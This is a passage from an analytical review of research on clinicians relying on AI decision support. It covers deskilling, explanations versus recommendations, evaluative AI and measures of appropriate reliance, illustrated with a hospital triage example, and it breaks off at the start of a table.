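The Norwegian result does not rule out some loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to roughly 23%. These doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may have paid it little attention, in which case it was unlikely to affect their skills. Of the seven inexperienced doctors, three did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The inexperienced doctors were also still learning during the study, which could have hidden a loss. Pedersen and colleagues see a similar problem in a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which found that detection without AI did not decline. Doctors may improve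 for other reasons over that time.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. The premise about skill is therefore plausible but unproven. There is some evidence that doctors look less carefully while they are used to AI help, but hardly any that they permanently lose an ability. Neither colonoscopy study compared a system that gives answers with one that gives only explanations, so neither shows that withholding the answer would have prevented a decline.

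### Do explanations help on their own?

Schemmer and colleagues tested their predictions against published experiments. Their search in early 2021 found 256 articles. They kept five, which reported 12 experiments where people saw an explanation but no recommendation. They counted each type of explanation as a separate experiment. None of the five articles measured engagement, so the first prediction went untested, and none followed people long enough to observe deskilling.

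Five of the experiments found a significant improvement in performance and none found a significant decline. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. They were right 60.4% of the time without help and 70.7% of the time with signed highlights, which mark the words that influenced the model and use colour to show whether each word counted towards genuine or deceptive.

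The evidence is more divided than that total suggests. Two of the articles, on abusive comments and on guessing people's ages, reported that a visible AI prediction biased people towards it, but found no significant benefit from explanations. The other three found that explanations improved performance, but did not measure automation bias. So none of the five supports both the claim that recommendations do harm and the claim that explanations help without them.

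### How an explanation reveals the answer

Signed highlights can also reveal the model's hidden prediction. If most of the highlighted words are in the colour for "deceptive", the reader can tell what the model concluded. The gain of 10.3 percentage points may therefore come from people inferring the model's answer from the colours. Single-colour highlights reveal less because they show which words mattered, but not whether they counted for or against "deceptive".

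The loan counterfactual of Schemmer and colleagues reveals the AI's recommendation in the same way, since it lets the officer infer that the AI would refuse the loan. When there are only two possible outputs, a counterfactual reveals the output to anyone who knows which way the changed fact counts. Their mock-up of a loan screen has a similar weakness. It places the applicant's age, income and payment history on a scale from "No credit" to "Credit", so an officer can see which side most of the facts fall on. Similar past cases can also amount to a recommendation, for example if nine of the ten most similar applicants got their loans.

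With three options, an explanation may leak only part of the recommendation. Suppose the clinician reads this about the 58-year-old nurse with average symptoms: "The output would be different if this patient were 60." The clinician knows that the hospital favours patients under 60, so being 60 would lower the nurse's score. The recommendation can't be "home", since no placement is lower, but it could be either intensive care or the ward.

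A hospital could measure how much the explanations reveal about the model's output by showing clinicians only the explanations and asking them to guess the output. If they nearly always guess correctly, the system is giving what Silver called quasi-suggestive guidance, and the hospital should test it as it would test a recommendation. But the hospital should not aim for guesses no better than chance. An explanation that reveals nothing about the model's output might draw attention to an overlooked blood test, but it could not show the clinician how the test result affected that output.

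### Learning from explanations

The leak may matter less if the benefit comes from working out the answer, even when this is easy. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tested whether people learn from AI help while making decisions about food. Participants chose which of two meals had more fat, protein, carbohydrate or fibre. Each of eight nutrition facts, such as that avocados are high in fat, was the key to three questions. One question measured what participants already knew, another came with AI help, and a third measured what they had learned.

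In an experiment with 251 people, those who saw a recommendation with an explanation made better choices while they had the help, but they learned no more than when people got no help and were told only whether they were right. In another experiment, 268 people made a first choice before seeing the advice, and again they did not learn. In two experiments, with 221 and 300 people, those who saw only the explanation made better choices and also learned.

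An explanation such as "avocados are a significant source of fat" makes the answer fairly obvious when only one of the meals contains avocado. People still had to connect the fact to the meals, and Gajos and Mamykina think this effort produced the learning, though they inferred the effort from what people learned and did not measure it directly. If they are right, the benefit might fade as people get used to a system. A loan officer who has seen 500 screens may read the answer from the colours at a glance, with no more thought than a recommendation requires.

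The experiment also favoured learning because the simulated AI was always right, although participants were told it sometimes made mistakes. Its explanations stated general facts about food. Clinicians may learn much less from a feature attribution for one patient, and they may learn the wrong thing. A clinician who keeps seeing that a patient's profession raised the score could learn to favour nurses, even if hospital guidelines forbid it.

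Explanations that reveal the AI's answer can also help people learn. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that explanations often fail, even when people read them carefully, because they do not address what the person misunderstands. They found that revealing the AI's choice and contrasting it with the mistake a person was likely to make could improve people's own skills.

Surgical training is a more extreme case. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainees practised stitching kidney wounds with a surgical robot while an AI showed them the path an expert would follow. They did better than the control group even in three sessions without guidance, and in the last of these they were ahead on six key measures. The AI showed them what to do, but they were there to learn and still had to make every movement themselves, so they got practice that someone who only clicks "Approve"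 does not.

### Evidence about the person's own ideas

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) objects not only to the recommendation but also to the ordinary explanation, which helps a person evaluate only the option the AI prefers. Miller compares two friends, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always states an opinion and defends it, while Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and tells you what counts for and against it. By this comparison, a system that hides its answer but explains only that answer is still like Bluster.

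Miller proposes that decision support should resemble Prudence, and calls this evaluative AI. The person suggests a hypothesis, and the system supplies evidence for and against it. The system may rule out unlikely options, but it does not have to choose among the rest. Miller bases this on research showing that experts often start with an intuition and then test it. In a study of trainee anaesthetists that Miller cites, the best performers quickly settled on an idea and then looked for evidence against it. Those who became fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind did not do much better.

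In our triage example, suppose the nurse's blood oxygen is low. The tool sets aside "home" as unlikely. The clinician first thinks of the ward and selects it. The tool lists the evidence for it, perhaps normal blood pressure and no other illness, and the evidence against it, which is the low oxygen. The clinician then selects intensive care and sees the evidence for and against that. They remember that the oxygen sensor was loose, take another reading, and decide without ever getting a recommendation from the tool.

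The tool needs a way to measure evidence. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, used a quantity called the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis *h* and a fact *x*, it is

log [ P(*x* given *h*) / P(*x* given not *h*) ].

A positive weight is evidence for the hypothesis, a negative weight is evidence against it, and a weight of zero is neither. Suppose 60% of past patients who needed intensive care arrived with low oxygen, compared with 15% of the others. The ratio is 4, and its base-10 logarithm gives a weight of about 0.6 in favour of intensive care. Suppose also that 30% of those who needed intensive care were under 60, compared with 60% of the others. The ratio is 0.5 and the weight is about −0.3. If the two facts are independent within each group, the weights add up to about 0.3, which doubles the odds that the nurse needs intensive care.

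Evidence that doubles the odds of a patient needing intensive care can still leave that need unlikely. If one patient in five needs intensive care, the odds start at 1 to 4 and rise to 2 to 4, a probability of one in three. A clinician who sees that the evidence favours intensive care could easily overlook this. However, the clinician can also discount a fact that the model uses as given. Le and colleagues include a term for this in their formula, and give the example of a dermatologist who ignores dense hair in an image even though the model gives it a high weight. Similarly, if the nurse's oxygen reading came from a loose sensor, the clinician can set its weight to zero.

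*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that produces this kind of evidence for images of possible skin cancers. It breaks each image down into concepts and shows how much each concept counts for or against each diagnosis.

People using evaluative AI can still work out which option the model would recommend. When all the hypotheses start out equally likely, the model predicts the one with the largest total weight of evidence, so anyone who adds up the evidence for every option can find it. But they now also see the case for the alternatives.

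### Testing evaluative AI

Le and colleagues tested their version on 302 people recruited online, who judged whether each of 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six facts about each house. One group also saw the model's answer and the evidence for it. Another saw that evidence without being told which price it referred to. A third group could see the evidence for and against all three prices. The researchers chose the houses so that the model was wrong on half of them.

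| What people saw | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed with it when it was right | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer and its evidence | 73.9% | 17.8% | 0.290 |
| The evidence with the answer hidden | 54.2% | 41.3% | 0.295 |
| The evidence for all three answers | 53.3% | 24.4% | 0.267 |

The Brier score measures whether people were confident when they were right and doubtful when they were wrong. A lower score is better. The group with evidence for all three answers did significantly better than the other two groups, though the differences were small.

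The second row shows what can happen when a designer does keep the evidence from revealing the model's answer. People who could not tell which price the evidence supported disagreed with the model far more often when it was right. In a separate study, Le and colleagues asked 95 people to explain their choices in writing. Those who saw evidence without an answer often ignored the evidence and relied on what they already knew about houses. Gajos and Mamykina may have found a benefit from explanations alone because their explanations were much easier to connect to the answer.

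People who saw evidence for every price used it more, and sometimes noticed that two prices were equally well supported. But they could still be misled when the evidence favored the wrong price. For one house whose correct price was "high", all the evidence for "medium" was positive and there was strong evidence against "high". Every participant in the written study with this display chose "medium".

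The participants were also not experts, and they had only three options to compare. An experienced doctor might use the evidence better, or might ignore it.

### Systems that ask questions

In *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke object that evaluative AI still automates much of the thinking. The person chooses which hypothesis to examine, but the machine finds and weighs the evidence on its own. In the four-stage model of Parasuraman and colleagues, this automates the analysis but leaves the decision to the person.

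Holmberg and colleagues point to a different design, the Reflection Machine, which asks questions based on the data and the person's own analysis. Suppose the clinician enters "ward" and gives "stable" as the reason. The system might ask, "Which signs would show that this patient was getting worse?" or "How does the change in oxygen since arrival fit with this?" The clinician has to do the analysis to answer.

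Questions can also reveal the model's recommendation. If the system asks only when the model disagrees with the clinician, every question signals disagreement. With only two options, that reveals the model's answer completely. To avoid this, the system would have to question some decisions that the model agrees with, which takes up time on patients who were already going to the right place. The content of a question can also reveal the recommendation, since a question about falling oxygen plainly suggests intensive care.

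Holmberg and colleagues make a conceptual argument and report no experiment of their own. They accept that less automation does not guarantee an engaged decision maker. A clinician who has been asked the same question many times may answer it as mechanically as they would click "Approve".

### What withholding costs

In the experiment by Le and colleagues, people shown evidence for every option instead of a recommendation were 20.6 percentage points less likely to agree with the model when it was wrong, but also 6.6 points less likely to agree when it was right. We can use these figures to estimate roughly when withholding the recommendation helps. If the model is right in a fraction *a* of cases, and if we generously assume that everyone who avoided a wrong answer found the right one, withholding the recommendation gains 20.6(1 − *a*) points and loses 6.6*a*. These are equal when *a* is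 about 0.76. With a model that is right more often than that, recommendations would lead to more correct decisions.

When people see the evidence but not the model's answer, the same calculation gives a break-even accuracy of about 46%, so even a model that was right half the time would do better by giving its answer.

These figures depend on people treating a more accurate model the same way, which they might not. They also count all errors as equal and leave out any effect on skill. Still, the model in the experiment was wrong half the time, and few hospitals would buy a model that inaccurate. With a good model, the main reasons to withhold its answer would be to preserve skill, or to avoid errors so serious that preventing a few of them is worth losing correct advice in a larger number of cases.

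The extra time needed is harder to estimate. All three groups in the housing experiment took about 18 minutes, so examining several options did not slow people down, but they were not working through a queue of patients. If reading the evidence adds two minutes per patient, the thirtieth person in a queue for one clinician waits almost an hour longer. Schemmer and colleagues expect that a system that produces an answer but does not show it may annoy people under time pressure. One compromise they suggest is to provide the recommendation on request.

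*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a long-term clinical case study, also notes that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation. Miller recommends evaluative AI for important, infrequent decisions where the person is accountable and has time to explore. Pandemic triage decisions are important, but they are frequent and rushed. The cases that most deserve careful thought may be those where two patients both need the last bed, and the evidence only partly settles who should get it. Miller acknowledges that evaluative AI does not help determine how much each outcome matters to the people it affects.

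## Recommendations with explanations, and when people follow them

If the triage screen does show "intensive care", the clinician must decide whether to accept that recommendation. Designers often add an explanation, hoping it will help people accept good advice and notice bad advice. But it may instead make people accept more advice, good or bad. Either effect can raise overall accuracy, so researchers need measures that distinguish the two.

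### Two rates of reliance

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) ask people for an answer, show them the AI's advice and then let them change their answer. They calculate two rates. Among cases where the person was initially wrong and the AI right, relative AI reliance is the share in which the person switched to the correct advice. Among cases where the person was initially right and the AI wrong, relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept the correct answer. Someone who could always tell good advice from bad would score 1 on both.

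Both rates leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. If a clinician has already chosen the ward and the AI then recommends the ward, the clinician's final decision doesn't show whether the advice mattered.

Suppose a clinician places 100 patients before seeing what the AI recommends:

| Before the advice | Patients | Correct placements after the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 60 |
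| Only the clinician right | 12 | 12*b* |
| Only the AI right | 20 | 20*a* |
| Neither right | 8 | 0 |

Alone, the clinician would place 72 patients correctly and the AI 80. Together they would place 60 + 12*b* + 20*a* correctly. If *a* is 0.7 and *b* is 0.6, the total is 60 + 7.2 + 14 = 81.2, slightly more than the AI alone.

If the hospital adds a persuasive explanation that raises *a* to 0.9 but lowers *b* to 0.3, the total is 60 + 3.6 + 18 = 81.6, so accuracy rises slightly. But the clinician now abandons 8.4 correct judgements instead of 4.8, which a hospital that measured only accuracy would not detect.

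The clinician has also become worse at telling good advice from bad. Without the explanation, they switched to correct advice 70% of the time and to wrong advice 40% of the time, a gap of 30 points. With it, they switched 90% and 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points. This gap equals *a* + *b* − 1, and it is zero for someone who is equally likely to follow good and bad advice. If such a clinician followed the AI in a fraction *p* of disagreements, they would place 72 + 8*p* patients correctly, which is never more than the AI's 80. Complementarity therefore depends on some ability to tell good advice from bad.

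The smaller gap matters most if the AI gets worse. Suppose the hospital starts to receive a different kind of patient, so that only the clinician is right on 20 patients and only the AI is right on 12. The total number of correct decisions would be 80.4 at the original rates. It would be 76.8 at the rates produced by the persuasive explanation, fewer than the clinician would get right alone.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that, in yes-or-no decisions, an explanation can improve accuracy solely by getting people to accept more recommendations, as long as the AI is usually right. Two explanations may also look equally effective even when one leads people to overrule the AI more often and the other less often.

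The calculation assumes that the clinician keeps every answer the AI agrees with, and otherwise ends up with either their own first answer or the AI's, so the total can't exceed 92. With three possible placements, though, the clinician and the AI may disagree and both be wrong, and the disagreement might prompt the clinician to think again and choose the third option. The calculation also treats all errors as equally serious and uses the same two rates for easy and difficult patients.

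These rates are also hard to measure, because many clinicians see the AI's advice before they form a view, and asking them for an answer first may change how they treat the advice. When the advice is visible from the start, researchers can measure only how often people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, reports that little research has yet tested whether they are valid across different fields.

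### How explanations change the two rates

Schemmer and colleagues tested explanations on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or deceptive. Half the participants saw only the AI's answer, and the others also saw which words had influenced it and in which direction. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them.

Explanations raised *a* from 29.6% to 38.9%, while *b* fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, a difference well within the range of chance. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that explanations can reduce underreliance without simply making people rely on the AI more.

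They also interpret the high value of *b* as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the figures don't really support this. Without explanations, people switched to correct advice 29.6% of the time and to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, so they could barely tell correct advice from wrong advice. They were mostly reluctant to change their minds. With explanations, the rates were 38.9% and 30.5%, a larger but still modest gap, and the rise in *a* was only borderline significant (p = 0.05). At these rates, our triage clinician would make 74.5 correct placements without explanations and 76.1 with them. Both totals are higher than the clinician's alone and lower than the AI's alone.

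Other kinds of explanation have made people more willing to accept wrong advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanations that show examples with ones that show which features mattered. People who saw examples had a higher *a* than people who saw only features, by between 0.3% and 32.9%, but a lower *b* than people who saw no explanation, by between 1.0% and 24.6%. The ranges are too wide to say how large either effect is, but both suggest that examples led people to accept more advice, good and bad.

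A more recent experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), tested explanations in ordinary language for an AI that combined different types of data into one recommendation and for an AI that gave separate advice for each type. Explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points for the combined advice and 3.8 points for the separate advice. People overruled wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, but this difference was not significant. The experiment also did not detect a difference between how much explanations increased acceptance of correct advice and of wrong advice, so the researchers warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

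### Whether people and AI do better together

Early studies often reported that AI advice with explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI alone was more accurate in these studies than people using its advice. In one experiment on deceptive reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. When the AI is that much better than people, almost anything that persuades them to accept its advice will improve their results.

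Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. In their study, 1,626 people judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. On all three tasks, people with AI advice did better than either people or the AI alone. But explanations did not significantly improve on showing only how confident the AI was. The explanations raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

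The triage formula shows why these effects can cancel out. If only the clinician is right on 16 patients and only the AI is right on another 16, the total is 60 + 16(*a* + *b*). An explanation that raises *a* by 0.2 and lowers *b* by 0.2 leaves the total unchanged.

Bansal and colleagues also tried an adaptive explanation, in which the AI explained only its own answer when it was confident and explained the alternative as well when it was unsure. This did not significantly improve accuracy either, though there were hints that people's agreement with the AI shifted in the right direction.

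The complementarity that Bansal and colleagues found turned out to be unusual. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, a medium to large difference, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the people or the AI alone. On tasks where people chose among fixed options, the loss was 0.27. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

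The effect of combining people and AI depended on who was better at the task. The combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgement.

They illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same procedure for different tasks. In judging hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73% and the two together 90%.

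Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, the same researchers published a new analysis in *AutoAnalysis* restricted to generative AI, such as chatbots (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents found the studies and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse by 0.35 than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure rests on much less evidence, because only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone. When the most unusual experiments are excluded, people with AI still did worse in that comparison, by 0.20.

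Unlike the earlier analysis, this one found that explanations went with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as exploratory, because experiments that included explanations may have differed in other ways, and they did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. There is also a more basic problem. Where the AI is better than the people, explanations that merely increased acceptance would produce exactly this pattern. The association would be more impressive if it also held for complementarity, but Vaccaro and colleagues report it only for gains over people alone. (Dividing the work between people and AI went with better results on both measures.)

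A hospital whose AI is better than its clinicians should therefore not assume that the two together will be better still. Results varied greatly between experiments, so the averages don't show what will happen at a particular hospital. Each hospital should test the AI alone, its clinicians alone, and its clinicians with the AI, because otherwise it cannot know whether clinicians do more good than harm when they overrule the AI.

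### Experiments with clinicians

Evidence is mixed on whether doctors notice wrong medical advice more easily than people recruited online notice a deceptive review.

In two experiments, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave practising physicians an AI system that classified fictitious patients as highly or barely sensitive to a treatment. The classification was wrong, because all the patients were equally sensitive. The physicians treated one patient after another and saw each outcome, so they had enough information to discover the error. The treatment was moderately effective for everyone in one experiment and had no effect in the other.

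In both experiments, physicians generally trusted the classification and struggled to learn from the results. When the treatment was useless, they also failed to realise this, even though patients recovered just as often without it. Viñas told DHInsights that this was partly a "causal illusion", the belief that one event causes another when it doesn't. The physicians' results closely resembled those of lay people in an earlier study by the same researchers.

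These experiments tested only the classifications, so they don't show whether an explanation would have helped. They do cast doubt on the idea that clinicians will learn when an AI is unreliable by using it for long enough. Learning this would be even harder in triage, because clinicians often never find out what happened to a patient.

Training in AI does not seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which 44 AI-trained physicians received recommendations from a language model. Those given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. Because both groups had AI advice, the trial cannot show whether the physicians with flawed advice would have done better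 with none.

The best recent evidence in favour of explanations comes from a randomised trial in *The Lancet Digital Health*, described in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026). In the trial, 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians looked for bleeding in the skull. Each reviewed 50 scans under three conditions: without AI, with an AI prediction alone, and with a prediction plus marks on the scan. The AI's advice was right 80% of the time.

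When the AI was right and marked the scan, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times the odds without AI. For example, if clinicians were right on 80% of scans without AI (odds of 4 to 1), they would be right on about 88% with correct, marked predictions (odds of about 7.4 to 1). Clinicians also became more confident and rated the marked predictions as slightly more useful than unmarked ones.

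The figure of 1.84 is weaker evidence for explanations than it seems, because it compares correct, explained advice with no advice at all. Much of the improvement may come from the prediction rather than the marks. The figure also excludes the fifth of cases in which the AI was wrong, where marks might have made a mistake more convincing.

The trial also found that rejecting correct advice reduced performance more than accepting wrong advice did. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, apparently an earlier version of the same study, takes its title from this result. Part of the reason may be that correct advice was four times as common as wrong advice. If clinicians rejected 10% of the correct advice and accepted 40% of the wrong advice, each would cause 8 errors per 100 scans. With a less accurate AI, overreliance could do more harm than underreliance.

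Xu and colleagues found a contrasting result in skin diagnosis, published in *Nature Medicine* as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people* (2026). According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, clinicians resisted wrong advice better than lay people did, and performed best when they saw the AI's prediction without an explanation. So clinical expertise gives some protection against bad advice, but explanations do not necessarily add to it.

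The form of the explanation also matters. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* summarises an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues (2026) on how language models present their advice to radiologists. Step-by-step reasoning led to the most accurate diagnoses. A list of possible diagnoses, a format doctors know well, made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions. This is a little surprising, since a list of alternatives ought to remind them that the AI's top suggestion may be wrong. Perhaps the familiar format made the advice look more trustworthy.

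Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked ten sonographers to estimate the length of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. Seeing the AI's prediction without an explanation reduced their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Trust, reliance and performance varied among the sonographers. Given this variation and only ten participants, a hospital can learn little from the average effect of explanations about how its own staff would respond.

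### When an explanation makes checking easier

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) offers the most convincing account of these mixed results. They argue that overreliance is a choice, though not always a conscious one. People can do the task themselves, check the AI's answer or simply accept it, and they weigh the effort of each against what a correct answer is worth to them. An explanation reduces overreliance only if it saves people enough effort in checking the answer.

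As a simplified example, suppose accepting a wrong recommendation is as bad for the clinician as 30 minutes of extra work, and the AI is wrong on 20% of patients. If a check always catches the error, it is worth up to 0.2 × 30 = 6 minutes of the clinician's time. If checking means going through the whole record for 10 minutes, the clinician will accept the recommendation unchecked. An explanation that cuts the checking time to 8 minutes makes no difference, while one that cuts it to 3 minutes makes checking worthwhile.

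If the AI improves and is wrong on only 5% of patients, the limit falls to a minute and a half, and even the 3-minute check is no longer worth the effort. So as an AI improves, its explanations have to become quicker to check if people are to keep checking them. The calculation is based on the burden of a wrong placement on the clinician, but the harm to the patient may be far greater, so a choice that makes sense for a hurried clinician can still be bad for the hospital.

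Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 participants, in which a simulated AI helped people find the exit of a maze. Explanations did not affect overreliance when the mazes were easy, but when they were harder, people who saw explanations accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the answers. Overreliance also fell when the explanations were easier to understand, and when a correct answer earned more money. In the last study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to understand and on explanations for difficult mazes.

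The account could explain why so many earlier experiments found no benefit. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that someone who wants to check an AI's argument about a passage still has to read the passage, and by then they could have answered the question themselves. Similarly, if an AI estimates the calories in a photographed meal and explains its answer by listing the calories in each ingredient, checking the list takes about as much effort as making the estimate.

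Mazes are a favourable test, however, because anyone can follow a path and see whether it reaches the exit. An explanation can make some of the facts behind a triage decision easier to check, but no explanation can make the decision itself as easy to check as a path through a maze. If the screen shows "low oxygen" next to the reading and the time it was taken, the clinician can look at the sensor and take another reading. A feature attribution such as "symptoms 2, age 0.25, profession 0.25" is just as quick to read, but it doesn't help the clinician check whether the patient needs intensive care.

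The brain-scan result fits this account reasonably well. A mark on the scan shows the radiologist where to look, and the radiologist can then judge whether the marked area contains blood. But correct advice with marks saved only 1.81 seconds per scan compared with no AI, a difference that was not statistically significant, so checking may have become easier without becoming faster. The marks could also simply have made the advice more persuasive. If the AI overlooks a bleed, it won't mark it, so the radiologist still has to search the whole scan.

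*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) provides some indirect support for the idea that people treat an AI's explanations as a reason to believe it and use the underlying evidence to check it. Participants could use the explanations, the evidence or both. Those who used the explanations more tended to report relying on the AI more, while those who used the evidence more tended to report relying on it less. These were correlations, and the one for explanations was small. People who already distrusted the AI may have gone looking for the evidence.

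### Testing the account on language models

Language models can explain any answer fluently, right or wrong, so they are a hard test for this account. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied these explanations using visual puzzles and logic questions written in words.

In one experiment, 27 students tried to find the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. They gave an answer, then saw an AI's answer, and then saw either a written explanation or a heatmap showing which parts of the picture had influenced the AI. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the AI's answer, but rose when they saw the explanation.

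In another experiment, 100 students in five groups solved similar puzzles. The AI's advice was wrong on four puzzles out of ten, so each group with AI help received wrong advice 80 times. Students who saw a language model's written explanation still found the correct answer in 13 of these 80 cases (16.2%), while those who saw the AI's estimated probability for each option did so in 30 (37.5%).

The differences among the groups with AI help were not quite statistically significant (p = .055), despite the apparently large advantage for probabilities, and each group had only 20 students. The explanations also came from Anthropic's language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the probabilities came from a model built for this type of puzzle, so some of the difference could be due to the particular mistakes each model made. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly among the groups with AI help,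 though all of them did much better than students without AI.

The logic questions reversed the pattern. Here 80 students in four groups received advice from OpenAI's ChatGPT-5, again wrong on four questions out of ten:

| What students saw | Accepted correct advice | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
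| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The model's explanations helped students accept good advice and overcome bad advice. Only the students who saw the explanations did better than the AI, which scored 60%. There was no group without AI help, so we can't tell whether they also did better than students would have done alone. Even with explanations, students failed to find the right answer in more than half of the cases where the AI was wrong.

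The effort needed to check an explanation can account for the reversal. A student can compare a written argument with a written question, sentence by sentence. To check a written explanation of a visual puzzle, the student has to translate the words back into shapes, which might take as much effort as solving the puzzle. Cohen and colleagues suggest something similar, but they note that the experiments also used different models, explanations and probabilities, so they can't say which difference mattered.

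The results for the experts' explanations are harder to fit to this account. Those explanations were also written in words, yet students who saw them were right 17 percentage points less often than students who saw the model's explanations. Students rated the model's explanations as clearer, so they may have been easier to check. But nobody measured how much effort checking took, and without that measurement the account can too easily be made to fit any result afterwards. A better test would keep the model and its mistakes the same, vary only how easy the explanation is to check, and record how long people spend checking it.

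### The AI's record on similar cases

An explanation is about one recommendation. A clinician could instead see how often the AI has been right about similar patients, as in the example of 17 correct answers out of 20. This track record can help the clinician decide whether to check the recommendation or whose judgement to follow, but it doesn't help them check it.

In our example of 100 patients, the AI alone is right on 20 patients and the clinician alone on 12. Suppose the hospital finds that the AI's mistakes have a pattern:

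| Patients on whom only one of them is right | Only the AI right | Only the clinician right |
|---|---|---|
| One illness | 18 | 2 |
| Several illnesses | 2 | 10 |

A clinician who knew this could follow the AI for patients with one illness and their own judgement for the others. They would get 60 + 18 + 10 = 88 placements right, compared with 80 for the AI alone. Both rates would be high, with *a* at 0.9 and *b* at about 0.83, even though the clinician had not examined any explanations.

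This works only because the mistakes have a pattern. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if the mistakes are random, the best policy is always to follow whichever of the two is better on average. In this example, that means following the AI, for a total of 80.

The hospital would also have to show the clinician how often the AI is right when the two disagree, because the AI's overall accuracy can mislead. Suppose they agree, correctly, on 50 other patients with several illnesses. The AI is then right on 52 out of 62 such patients, or 84%, and the clinician is right on 60. In the 12 cases where they disagree, the AI is right only twice.

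A record based on few patients is also imprecise. A record of 17 out of 20 is consistent with a true accuracy from about 64% to 95%, and matching past patients more closely to the present one leaves fewer of them to count. The record also goes out of date if the hospital updates the model or starts to see different patients.

A probability calculated by the model doesn't require finding similar patients, but it is useful only if it is accurate, meaning that the model is right about 90% of the time when it gives a probability of 90%. In the experiment with logic questions, the language model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, which may be why the probabilities helped so little. The probabilities for the visual puzzles were more spread out across the options and gave students more reason to doubt the answer.

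There is less evidence on showing people the AI's past accuracy than on showing them explanations. Cabrera and colleagues told some participants how accurate the AI was on the type of case in front of them, but the results for hotel reviews and birds that Vaccaro and colleagues quote do not isolate the effect of this information. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis found that displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference. This is a reason for caution, although a model's confidence in one answer differs from its past accuracy on similar cases.

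A trial registration reproduced by Syfrah describes a more direct test with physicians. They assess six cases with recommendations from a language model, and half of the recommendations contain deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group sees only the recommendations. The other first learns how accurate the model is on standard medical datasets, then sees a coloured confidence signal with each recommendation. If this group accepts fewer errors, the trial won't show whether the accuracy information or the coloured signals made the difference, because the same physicians see both.

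## When the advice arrives and who asks for it

A hospital can also keep the same recommendation but change when the clinician sees it. The system could recommend intensive care before the clinician has looked at the patient, after they have decided where to send the patient, or only if they ask.

### Seven patterns of interaction

*Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (Gomez et al., 2025) reviews 105 articles from 2013 to June 2023 in which people made decisions with help from an AI. It breaks the experiments down into 131 sequences of steps and identifies seven recurring patterns. The table applies each pattern to one triage patient.

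| Pattern | What happens in triage | Sequences | In health care |
|---|---|---|---|
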